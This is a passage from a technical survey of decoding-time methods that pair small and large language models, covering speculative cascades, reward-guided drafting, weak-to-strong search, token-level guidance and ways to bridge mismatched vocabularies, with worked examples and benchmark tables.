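where m is a margin that the user sets. Otherwise the target is q, and the draft is certain to pass. A larger margin saves more time because the program turns to the large model less often.

In the four-token example, the small model's highest probability is 0.75 and the large model's is 0.50, so the program keeps the small model's draft. This is right only if the small model's confidence is justified. If the small model is overconfident, the program will accept mistakes, many of which the exact rule would have rejected.

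Narasimhan and colleagues also derive the best rule for trading off errors against rejected drafts. It multiplies the margin by the total variation distance between p and q, which is exactly the chance that switching to p leads to a rejection. Switching adds time only when a draft is rejected, so if the two models nearly agree, a small advantage in the large model's confidence is enough to justify following it.

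"Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding" tests speculative cascades on Google's Gemma and T5 models for summarisation, translation, reasoning, programming and question answering. It reports a better balance of quality and speed than either ordinary cascades or speculative decoding. In a preliminary test on T5, choosing between the models by their confidence produced better translations and summaries than the large model alone over a range of settings. The small model can evidently improve the output when it is sometimes right where the large model is wrong. That test ran the large model at every position, so it showed a possible gain in quality but no gain in speed.

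### Judging whole steps by a reward

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a line of mathematics is correct, so some methods use another model to judge it. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the small model draft a complete reasoning step, which is then scored by a process reward model, a model trained to judge intermediate steps. If the score reaches a threshold, the program keeps the step. Otherwise it discards the step and the large model writes a new one. The decision does not use the large model's probabilities.

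The paper reports up to 4.4 times less arithmetic than the large model alone on mathematics and science tests, and an average accuracy up to 3.5 points higher than with speculative decoding. Less arithmetic does not necessarily mean a shorter wait. The reward model also adds arithmetic of its own. In one configuration, the drafter had 1.5 billion weights, and the large model and reward model had 7 billion each. Scoring a step there takes about as much arithmetic as writing it with the large model, so large savings require a large model much bigger than the reward model.

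A small calculation shows how the result can beat the large model. Suppose that 60% of the small model's steps and 80% of the large model's are correct, and the reward model never errs. The program keeps the 60% and has the large model replace the rest, of which 80% come out right:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92

But the improvement comes from the scoring. If the large model also wrote the first attempt and retried after a low score, its accuracy would be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96. Using the small model only reduces the compute needed for the first attempt. If the reward model accepted half of the small model's wrong drafts, accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.76, below what the large model achieves alone.

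According to *Arbitrage* (2025), a fixed threshold also wastes some of the large model's work by calling it after every low score, even for steps it is unlikely to improve. *Arbitrage* instead calls the large model only when it predicts that the large model's step will score higher than the draft. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) removes the separate reward model and judges each step by signals from the models themselves, including how well several sampled versions of the step agree. This saves computation, but checking for agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the samples share.

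## Should the small model guide every word, or only some choices?

Proxy-tuning adds the small models' correction at every token, even where the large model was already right. If one correction in a hundred does harm, a 300-token response contains three harmful ones on average, and the text after each one continues from the mistake. A correction can also turn out not to suit the rest of the sentence, because the program chooses each word before the rest is written.

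Researchers have tried two remedies. Some methods use the small models to score longer passages instead of single tokens. Others still use them to correct single tokens, but only where the large model is uncertain.

### Choosing among passages

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model's probabilities alone. The large model writes several passages, and a small tuned model and its untuned version determine which of them it continues. The score of a text y is

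score(y) = log q⁺(y) − log q(y)

This is the implicit reward behind proxy-tuning, added up over all the tokens so far. The search keeps W partial responses, samples K continuations of each, and makes every continuation L tokens long. With W = 2, K = 2 and L = 30, it works like this:

1. The large model writes two 30-token continuations of each partial response, which gives four candidates.
2. Both small models read the candidates, and the program computes each one's score from its first token onwards.
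3. The program keeps the two candidates with the highest scores, even if both continue the same partial response.
4. It repeats these steps until the responses are complete and returns the one with the highest score.

The example of the opening words X and Y in the proxy-tuning section shows the benefit of waiting. Suppose tuning changed the small model's probabilities for X and Y equally. After Y, the two small models give the same probabilities, so the ending adds nothing to the score. After X, the ending that tuning favours adds log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, and the other ending subtracts about 1.61. The search can therefore rank X with the favoured ending above Y, and Y above X with the other ending, which a rule that scores only the opening word can't do.

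Scoring unfinished text has some theoretical support. Let V(y′) be the value of an unfinished response y′, meaning the reward that the small tuned model can expect to reach from there, less the penalty for drifting from the untuned model. In the theory behind proxy-tuning, each token's log-ratio is proportional to the change in value that the token causes. Adding up these changes cancels all the intermediate values:

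λ × score(y′) = V(y′) − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest value. But this value assumes that the small tuned model will finish the response, when the large model will. Longer passages reduce this problem because more of the large model's text is already there to judge, but they also give the program fewer chances to drop a bad start.

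The large model writes every candidate, which limits how much the small models can change its output. If each passage is a complete response, the search becomes best-of-N sampling, and no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the large model alone. With shorter passages, the program chooses between candidates many times per response, so the small models have more influence. The small models score finished text, so they don't need to share the large model's vocabulary.

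### Results with larger models

Zhou and colleagues first used a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights to steer models with up to 8 billion. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to summarise Reddit posts. The search kept four partial responses at a time and tried four continuations of each, all five tokens long. They compared this method with best-of-16 and, where the vocabularies matched, with proxy-tuning.

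On summaries, the search clearly beat both baselines and came close to direct fine-tuning, although most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2. On film reviews, proxy-tuning beat the search when set to the best of five strengths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive tone mostly requires changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", while a summary requires changing whole phrases. Their other tests are consistent with this explanation. With 16 candidates per step, keeping only one partial response gave the best film reviews, while keeping eight gave the best summaries. Very short passages worked best for reviews and medium ones for summaries.

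A harder test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins after a correction for length. The guides were two tuned models with 7 billion weights, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each paired with its version from before preference training. On their own, Zephyr scored 13.2 and Tulu 2 scored 9.5. All four large models in the table scored higher than both, even without guidance.

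| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Best-of-N, Tulu pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The search improved every model. The Tulu pair helped Llama 3 70B more than the Zephyr pair did, even though the tuned Tulu model was weaker than the tuned Zephyr model. A guide's own score therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well the difference between its tuned and untuned versions ranks other models' answers.

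GPT-3.5 was available only through OpenAI's API, which did not cache earlier text and had to reprocess it at every step. Zhou and colleagues therefore used passages of 100 tokens instead of 30. Longer passages make the search more like best-of-N, which may be why the two methods scored almost the same on GPT-3.5.

### Better judgement, or only more attempts?

The search with Llama 3 70B wrote four texts to produce one response, so it is fair to ask whether the small models contributed anything beyond a reason to try four times. Suppose that a large model answers correctly 60% of the time and writes two answers. Both are right in 36% of cases, and exactly one is right in 48%. If the small models pick the right one in 70% of these mixed cases, the accuracy is

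0.36 + 0.48 × 0.70 ≈ 0.70

If the judge picks at random, accuracy stays at 0.60, and if it is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to about 0.55. Extra attempts therefore help only if the judge does better than chance. It needs this ability only where the large model's answers differ, and it doesn't need to be able to write a good answer itself.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which the program kept the texts to which the large model itself assigned the highest probability. With a beam of four texts, Llama 3 70B scored 34.9, compared with 34.4 for ordinary sampling. With a beam of 16, Llama 3 8B fell from 22.9 to 21.9. More candidates alone did not produce the gain, so the small pair's scores must have carried useful information. The control doesn't show that the large model was unable to supply this information, because a text's probability is a poor measure of its quality. The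 large model might have done better if prompted to compare the answers directly.

Best-of-N and the search can be compared at equal computation in the table, because both sampled the same number of texts and used the same score. For Llama 3 70B, best-of-4 accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained with the Zephyr pair and 1.5 of the 4.7 gained with the Tulu pair. The rest came from judging unfinished passages. Estimated from the number of weights in the models, both methods take about 4.8 times as much arithmetic as a single response from the large model. The wait grows by less, because the large model can write the four texts in parallel and the small models can read each passage in one pass.

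Proxy-tuning takes only about 1.2 times the arithmetic of the large model alone, but here it hardly helped. At the best of four guidance strengths, Llama 2 70B scored 15.5 with the Zephyr pair and 16.6 with the Tulu pair, compared with 16.2 on its own. The large models had already been instruction-tuned, so the small pair had much less to add than in the earlier tests with untuned models.

The small models seem to have supplied information about which answers people, or an AI judge, prefer. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the search would help on problems with a right answer, where a weak judge may not pick the better solution.

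### A small model trained to score each token

Another way to get a better signal is to train a small model specifically to correct every token, as Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) do in *GenARM*. An ordinary reward model learns to rate complete responses, so its ratings of unfinished ones are unreliable. An earlier method, ARGS, used such ratings to choose each token, and in their tests its longer responses often turned into gibberish.

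GenARM's guide is a small language model that gives each token a probability g. Its training data are pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Training minimises

−log σ(b × [Σ log g(preferred) − Σ log g(rejected)])

where each sum covers the tokens of one response, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's total rises above the rejected one's, so the guide learns to distribute one verdict over many tokens. During generation, the program computes

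new probability = p × g^β, rescaled to sum to one

At β = 1, g does the work of the ratio q⁺/q in proxy-tuning, so one small model replaces two.

Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can rank responses the same way as any other reward, even though the probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting log Σ exp(reward) from every response's reward turns the rewards into log-probabilities. This amount is the same for all responses to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is better. As with proxy-tuning, the theory is exact for complete responses but only approximate token by token.

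The main experiment used Tulu 2 models, which had already learned to follow instructions. A guide with 7 billion weights steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. The baselines were ARGS, best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-weight reward model, and the same models trained directly on preferences. The benchmark was again AlpacaEval 2, but with Tulu 2 7B as the opponent. GenARM beat ARGS and best-of-16 at every size. It did better than direct training at 7 billion weights and almost as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the starting model and the directly trained one.

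GenARM generates only one response, so extra attempts can't explain this result. Judging by the number of weights, steering the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 times the arithmetic of running it alone, while best-of-16 has to generate 16 complete responses. But the two methods also used differently trained reward models, which makes the comparison weaker evidence that judging single tokens helps.

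Xu and colleagues measured speed with a guide as large as the model it steered. On one Nvidia RTX A6000 chip, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM and 7.7 with ARGS. A method that tries out a short continuation for every candidate token took 130.5 seconds, and another that repeatedly samples short segments took 87.1. Generating text to look ahead is much slower than using a guide trained to anticipate the outcome.

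Developers can also use several guides at once. Xu and colleagues trained two guides with 7 billion weights each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used both to steer a model with 65 billion weights. Developers can shift the balance between the two goals by changing how strongly each guide steers the large model, without further training.

### Going back to an abandoned passage

Weak-to-strong search can't return to a passage it has dropped, so a low early score rules out everything that might have followed. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replace it with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The program builds a tree of partial responses and repeats four steps:

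1. It moves down from the prompt, picking the most promising branch at each fork, until it reaches a text that it has not yet extended.
2. The large model writes several continuations of this text.
3. The small tuned and untuned pair scores each continuation with the same log-ratio as before.
4. The program passes the best score back up the tree, so that the earlier forks leading to it look more promising.

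Finally, the program compares the scores of the most promising complete responses and returns the best one.

When choosing a branch, the program adds a bonus to each branch's score. The bonus is larger if the large model gives the branch a high probability and the program has rarely visited it. It also grows with the large model's uncertainty about what comes next, so the program explores more widely where several continuations are plausible. Removing the uncertainty term lowered Llama 3 8B's score on film reviews from 4.80 to 4.57, but made little difference on summaries (2.18 against 2.12).

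The guides had 124 million to 1 billion weights, and the larger models they steered had 7 or 8 billion. The baselines were best-of-16 and weak-to-strong search, with the same small models as judges. Separate reward models scored the responses. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Large model and task | Small pair | Small tuned, alone | Large, alone | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search | Tree search |
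|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | GPT-2, 124M | 0.12 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, summaries | GPT-2, 124M | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, requests | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, requests | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.58 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.14 |

The tree search did best on most of the models. Ding and colleagues report a 15.9% improvement, from 1.89 to 2.19, over weak-to-strong search rather than over the large model alone.

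With Llama 2 7B chat, both older methods made the summaries worse than no guidance did, and with the Qwen pair, best-of-N and the tree search both lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A weak guide can therefore make a strong model's output worse even when it only chooses among passages. The Qwen pair may have been a poor guide because its versions before and after tuning were so similar that comparing them gave little information about which answer was better. The same reward model gave them 0.58 and 0.35, compared with 0.64 and −0.82 for the two versions of the Llama guide.

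It is also unclear how much of the tree search's advantage came from extra computation. Ding and colleagues estimate the work per round as one pass of the large model plus one pass of the small models for each continuation. That is right for the one-token continuations they used for film reviews, but the continuations for summaries were three to five tokens long, and the large model needs a separate pass for each token. The program also repeats the round many times, and the comparison with the baselines doesn't hold total computation equal. For summaries, the tree search's scores are the best from up to nine settings, while each baseline had only one setting. The results show that the method can find better responses, but not that it does so more efficiently.

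### Correcting only the uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, go back to single tokens but leave most of them alone. Their program corrects a token only if the large model is unsure of it, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the four-token example, the large model's entropy is about 1.13. After "unic", where "orn" has a probability of 0.99, its entropy is below 0.2. Hu and colleagues found that a threshold of about 1.0 worked best for most models and tasks. With that threshold, the program would correct the choice among A, B, C and D but not "orn".

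Where the entropy is above the threshold, a value model rates each of the large model's ten most likely tokens by how good the response is likely to be if it continues with that token. The program then multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × rating) and rescales. In earlier methods, the value model learned to predict the final reward at every point in a response, which made its ratings almost uniform. Hu and colleagues require only that the average rating match the final reward, so individual tokens can receive more or less credit. To test this, they inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through responses. In one typical case, the new value model's ratings dropped by 4.8 standard deviations at the phrase, compared with 1.3 for the older kind.

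Most of the tests used value models as large as the models they guided, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The tests covered harmful requests, ordinary requests and misleading questions. The best results nearly always came from correcting between 20% and 80% of the tokens, and correcting more either didn't help further or made the responses worse. The choice of tokens also mattered, since correcting the same share at random did much less good. Correcting only the start of each response worked fairly well for harmful requests, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses, but not for ordinary ones.

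When the program corrected every token, raising the correction strength β often made Qwen3 models' answers to ordinary requests much worse. When it corrected fewer tokens, stronger guidance helped the same models. This is the most direct evidence that constant correction interferes with choices the large model was already making well.

#### Comparison at equal computation

Rating ten candidates at every token with an equally large value model takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Hu and colleagues therefore compared their method with best-of-8 and an eight-candidate passage search, which need no more computation than that. All three methods used the same value model. Correcting about 20% of the tokens usually matched best-of-8 with a quarter of the computation, and correcting 20% to 40% matched the passage search with a quarter to half.

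The gain here came from where the program applied the ratings, not from extra attempts. However, the comparison somewhat favours token-level correction, because the value model was trained to rate individual tokens. A reward model made for complete responses might have been a better judge for best-of-8.

Qwen3 models without instruction tuning matched their officially tuned versions on most tests when the program corrected 20% to 40% of the tokens. Llama 3 models did so only on harmful requests. Hu and colleagues say the gap remains because the untuned Llama models write less fluently, which guidance can't fix if none of the ten candidate tokens is good.

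They also tested smaller guides, using a 4-billion-weight value model to steer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and a 3-billion-weight one to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They report that guidance still worked well, and that it often worked best when an even smaller share of tokens was corrected. This makes sense if a weaker guide is right less often, since the program should then overrule the large model only where a mistake would do the least harm.

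However, these guides got some of their judgement from a larger model. They learned from the ratings of a reward model with 8 billion weights, as large as two of the three models they steered. The main evaluator was another reward model from the same series, which may share the first one's preferences, although a check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

#### Replacing tokens instead of adjusting them

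An earlier method, *Nudging* (2025) by Fei, Razeghi and Singh, also intervenes where the large model is uncertain. But as Hu and colleagues describe it, a small tuned model then writes the tokens in place of the large untuned model. This is simpler than adjusting probabilities, and it can introduce words that the large model would hardly ever choose, such as the opening of a polite refusal.

The disadvantage is that the program ignores which tokens the large model rates as likely at these points. In the earlier four-token example, replacing the token greedily would produce A, the small tuned model's first choice, whereas proxy-tuning favours B. Hu and colleagues did not compare their results with *Nudging*, because they saw no fair way to match a small model that writes text with one that only rates it, in both quality and the resources used to train them.

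Both methods also depend on the large model's uncertainty indicating where it needs help. But entropy can be high simply because several wordings are equally good, and then no correction is needed. A more serious problem is that when the large model is confidently wrong, its entropy is low, so the program never consults the small model, even if the small model has the right answer.

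## What must the two models share?

Contrastive decoding, proxy-tuning and speculative decoding all compare two models' predictions for the same next token, so in their ordinary form they require the models to share a vocabulary. If the models are poorly matched in other ways, speculative decoding is slower but its output is unaffected, whereas contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning can produce text with errors.

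### Why the tokens must line up

A model's logits are a list of numbers, and only the tokeniser records which token each position stands for. Subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's means subtracting the number at, say, position 5,000 in one list from the number at the same position in the other. The result is meaningless unless that position stands for the same token in both models. The ratio p/q in speculative decoding has the same requirement.

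Tokenisers often split the same word differently. In an example from *TokenTiming* (2025), "Scaling" is one token for the large model, but the small model's tokeniser splits it into "Scal" and "ing". The small model therefore has no logit for "Scaling" to subtract. Its logit for "Scal" can't be used instead, because it also covers other words that start this way, such as "Scalar".

Suppose the small model gives "Scal" a probability of 0.08 and then gives "ing" a probability of 0.5. The whole word "Scaling" has a probability of 0.04, but computing this requires running the small model again after "Scal", and many other tokens would need similar extra runs. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore argues that a program must first map both models' predictions to a common space.

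Two vocabularies of equal size can contain different tokens, or the same tokens in a different order. A program could then subtract one model's list of token scores from the other's and produce nonsense without raising an error. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens several pairs of models share. Mixtral-8x22B has 32,768 tokens in its vocabulary and the tiny Vicuna-68M has 32,000, but they share only 24,184.

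Models in the same family can also have different tokenisers. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (Fonał, 2026) describes Bielik, a family of Polish models. The 11-billion-weight version uses a tokeniser derived from Mistral's, while the 1.5-billion-weight version uses one made specially for Polish.

The size of the overlap is a poor predictor of how often a mismatch will occur in practice. Vicuna-68M shares only 12% of the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma 2 9B, but these include 99% of the distinct Gemma tokens that Timor and colleagues found in 50 summarisation prompts. Llama 3.1 shares 85% of its tokens with Qwen2.5, and *XBridge* (2026) reports that 97.1% of the Llama tokens in a sample of questions had a direct counterpart. Most of the others were multi-digit numbers, so the few mismatches could be disproportionately harmful in mathematics.

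### What each method needs

The table lists the requirements of each method in its standard form.

| Method | Same vocabulary? | What the program needs from the large model | Effect of an unsuitable small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Yes | Logits of all tokens above the plausibility threshold | Worse text |
| Proxy-tuning | Yes, for all three models | Logits of all tokens | Worse text |
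| Speculative decoding, sampling | Yes | Probabilities of all tokens at every drafted position | Slower, same text |
| Speculative decoding, greedy | Yes | The top token at every drafted position | Slower, same text |
| Passage scoring | No | Several continuations of a given text | Worse choices among the large model's own passages |

Anyone running an open model can read all of its logits, but a company that offers a model over the internet may reveal only a list of the most likely tokens with their logits, or no logits at all. Contrastive decoding can sometimes work with such a list. Shao and colleagues write the plausibility threshold in terms of logits, so a token stays a candidate if its logit is at least the top logit plus log α. With α = 0.1, a candidate's logit can be at most about 2.3 below the top one. If the last token on the company's list falls below the threshold, the list contains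 every candidate. Log-probabilities work just as well as logits here.

Proxy-tuning needs more of the large model's probabilities, because fine-tuning can promote a token that the large model ranks very low, such as the four hash signs that marked the final answer in the word-problem experiment. A list of the top five tokens would usually omit it. Even in the multiple-choice test with GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues had to drop the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four answer letters appeared in the list. They also point out that the tokenisers of closed models, including GPT-4's, are often public. That helps a developer build a small model with a matching vocabulary, but it doesn't give access to the large model's probabilities.

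Speculative decoding with sampling also needs the full distribution to draw a replacement token after each rejection. With greedy decoding, the large model's top token is enough.

Similar training data helps every method, but for different reasons. In contrastive decoding, it keeps the subtraction from reversing biases that only the small model has. In speculative decoding, it only raises the acceptance rate. Timor and colleagues give an extreme example in which the large model can write only "a" and the small model only "b". The program rejects every draft, but the output is still correct. Contrastive decoding has no such protection. If the small model rarely saw a token in training, that token can get a very large ratio p/q, and only the plausibility threshold can then exclude it.

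Passage scoring works even if the models have different vocabularies, but the small models must have learned what the score is meant to measure. A passage that stops in the middle of a word can get an unreliable score.

### Drafting in a different vocabulary

Timor and colleagues developed several ways to use a drafter with a foreign vocabulary while preserving the large model's distribution. One of them matches strings:

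1. The small model drafts several of its own tokens, and the program turns them into text.
2. The large model's tokeniser cuts this text into the large model's tokens.
3. The large model processes these tokens in one pass, and the program draws a token from the large model's distribution at each position.
4. The program keeps the drawn tokens for as long as they match the draft. At the first difference, it adds the token it drew and discards the rest of the draft.

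Every token in the output comes directly from p, so the small model can't change the text. But under sampling, the method accepts fewer drafts than the usual rule, because two independent draws have to agree. If the two models in the four-token example shared a vocabulary, string matching would accept a draft with probability

Σ p × q = 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.14 + 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 0.43

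compared with 0.75 under the usual rule. Even a drafter identical to the large model would match only 37% of the time. Under greedy choice there is no such loss, since both rules accept exactly the drafts that the large model ranks first.

Converting tokens to text and back can also alter them. Some tokenisers merge repeated spaces or remove accents, and Timor and colleagues found that this lowered the acceptance rate considerably. Their program therefore finds the longest stretch shared by the retokenised text and the tokens already accepted, and uses only what follows it as the new draft.

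#### Using only the shared tokens

The other practical method restricts the drafter to tokens that both vocabularies contain. Suppose that the small model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2 and a token that the large model lacks 0.2. The large model has the same probabilities as before: 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.04 for D. If the small model drafts from its original distribution, the program always rejects the unshared token, and the acceptance rate is

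min(0.50, 0.60) + min(0.30, 0.20) = 0.70

Removing the unshared token and rescaling the rest gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. The acceptance rate becomes

min(0.50, 0.75) + min(0.30, 0.25) = 0.75

After rescaling, the program applies the ordinary acceptance rule, so the output follows p exactly. C and D can still appear because the program draws replacements from the large model's full vocabulary. Rescaling never lowers the acceptance rate, since it can only raise the small model's probability for each shared token.

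The restriction limits what the small model can write. If the large model's vocabulary lacks "Scal", the small model can no longer draft "Scaling" in its usual two pieces, "Scal" and "ing". String matching would allow that draft, because it compares the words after the large model's tokeniser has split them.

Timor and colleagues also describe a method that applies the usual acceptance rule, which accepts more drafts, to strings. The method has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the small model could write a given token. Qwen2's vocabulary allows 14 ways to write "hello", and adding up their probabilities would take 16 passes of the small model. For one longer token, they counted 65,536 ways. They consider the method practical only for small models whose vocabularies contain short tokens.

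#### Measured speeds

The table gives the time per token in milliseconds for pairs with different vocabularies. The greedy tests used string matching, and the sampling tests restricted the drafter to shared tokens. Each figure is an average over only 30 prompts.

| Large model and task | Drafter | Greedy, alone | Greedy, with drafter | Sampling, alone | Sampling, with drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
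| Gemma 2 9B, news summaries | Vicuna 68M | 36.6 | 26.6 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Phi-4, long documents | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.0 | 29.5 | 47.2 | 32.5 |
| CodeLlama 13B, program code | Tiny StarCoder | 132.4 | 45.5 | 144.4 | 106.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long documents | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 107.9 | 83.2 | 108.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.2 | 81.2 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long documents | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.6 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 42.3 |

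A foreign drafter made generation faster in the first four rows, but it more than doubled the greedy time per token for Llama 3.1 8B on news summaries. Some of that model's apparent gain on long documents may come from a slow baseline. Its times with the drafter were almost the same for both tasks, but without the drafter it took nearly three times as long on long documents as on news summaries.

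A fast drafter from the same family, where one existed, could do better. Llama 3.2 1B cut the sampling time for Llama 3.1 8B to 32.0 milliseconds on both tasks. But a drafter that shares the large model's vocabulary can still slow it down. Gemma 2 2B slowed Gemma 2 9B to 39.0 milliseconds under greedy decoding, while the much smaller Vicuna model sped it up.

Fonał tested string matching on Apple hardware, with Bielik 11B as the large model. Fonał could not restrict the drafter to shared tokens, because the tokens Bielik shares with Qwen and Llama lack most Polish word endings and accented letters. String matching also has difficulty with Polish. For example, the letter "w" can be a complete word meaning "in" or the start of a word such as "wino" (wine), and a tokeniser may use a different token for each. Including some of the preceding text in the conversion helped the tokeniser choose the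 correct token, which raised the acceptance rate with every drafter and on every dataset.

Generation was up to 1.7 times as fast as ordinary decoding on structured or repetitive text, but no faster on varied requests. The program accepted a smaller share of the drafts from the small Polish model than from Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama 3.2-1B, neither of which specialises in Polish. Fonał attributes this to the Polish model's special tokeniser. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the other two drafters also had different tokenisers from the large model's, and all three drafters differed in training.

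### Mapping one vocabulary onto another

Contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning need a more reliable conversion between vocabularies than drafting does, because no later check removes the errors. A simple approach pairs each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, such as "get" with "gets". *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (2024) warns that this can disturb the text and produce incomplete words.

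A program can also learn the mapping. *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) reports a manual check of 300 tokens for each of eight tasks. On average, about 95% of the most likely tokens still had the right meaning after the mapping. Errors ranged from mild, such as "research" becoming "study", to serious, such as an opening bracket becoming "H". Accuracy was lower on mathematics, at 93% for GSM8K and 91% for ASDiv. At 93%, a 100-token solution would contain about seven positions where the model's most likely token is mapped to the wrong one. The other model's probabilities may outweigh the error, but a single wrong number or symbol can ruin a calculation.

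Another option is to give one of the models a new vocabulary through further training. *TokAlign++* (2026) did this with Pythia models, which kept 99.4% of their average performance with Llama 3's vocabulary, 98.3% with Gemma's, and 96.2% with Llama 2's smaller one. A developer could adapt a small model to a large one this way and would have to do it only once. But the training also changes the small model, and both small models in a proxy-tuning pair would need the same training, or the difference between them would include the effects of the conversion.

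*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) uses text as a bridge between the two models' vocabularies. It mixes the logits of a tuned model into those of an untuned one, mainly to make the untuned model refuse harmful requests. In one test with Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which share a tokeniser, the three versions of the bridge gave results within 0.1 points of each other. This confirms that the bridge does no harm when the vocabularies match, but it doesn't show how much is lost when they differ.

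*Cool-Fusion* (2024) avoids mapping tokens. The models generate short pieces of text that end where all their tokenisers allow a cut, and the program picks the piece with the lowest average perplexity. The method is closer to passage scoring than to proxy-tuning because it can choose only among pieces the models have generated.

### Converting tokens into bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. If a program can work out each model's probabilities for the next byte, it can combine any two models by using these 256 values as a common vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* presents ByteSampler, a method for doing this.

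Simply giving the model the text so far and reading off its next-token probabilities fails when the text stops inside a token. After the tokens "Hello" and " wor", OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, whereas after "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The tokeniser always writes " world" as one token, so " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in training.

ByteSampler therefore considers every token sequence the tokeniser could produce for the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end. It multiplies the token probabilities along each sequence, groups the sequences by the byte that follows the text, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Dividing each group's sum by the overall total gives the next-byte distribution.

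The table uses invented probabilities to show this for a text that ends in "Scal". The large model has a single token for each word, and the small model writes "Scal" first, as in the earlier example.

| Next byte | Large model's token | Probability | Next-byte probability | Small model's tokens | Probability | Next-byte probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | Scaling | 0.06 | 0.6 | Scal + ing | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.040 | 0.5 |
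| e | Scale | 0.03 | 0.3 | Scal + e | 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 | 0.3 |
| a | Scalar | 0.01 | 0.1 | Scal + ar | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.2 |

The two next-byte columns refer to the same events, so the program can now subtract, average or compare them. The large model assigns "i" 1.2 times the probability that the small model does.

#### How exact it is, and what it costs

The conversion is exact except for the probability that a model gives to token sequences its tokeniser would never produce. That probability seems small. When the researchers excluded these sequences, the average prediction loss of OLMo 2 1B changed by less than 0.03%.

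But this exactness holds only for each model separately. A formula such as proxy-tuning's rescales the combined probabilities at every step, and rescaling after each byte gives a different result from rescaling after each token. Even two models with the same tokeniser could therefore produce different text when combined byte by byte than when combined token by token.

Finding the possible sequences takes little work, because only the last few bytes of the text can still belong to more than one token. For random excerpts of 100 characters, the model had to process an average of 0.72 tokens on top of the usual 23.5. The method is slow mainly because the program has to run the model for every byte instead of every token. Llama 3.1 8B generated 37.1 bytes a second this way, compared with 182.7 normally. Proxy-tuning also requires running two small models for every byte.

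ByteSampler works only with one common type of byte-pair encoding tokeniser. Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging adjacent pieces of text. ByteSampler supports Llama 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not Llama 2 or Gemma. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) extends the idea to exact conversions between any two byte-pair vocabularies, so a program doesn't always have to work with single bytes. These conversions are meant for training one model on another's predictions.

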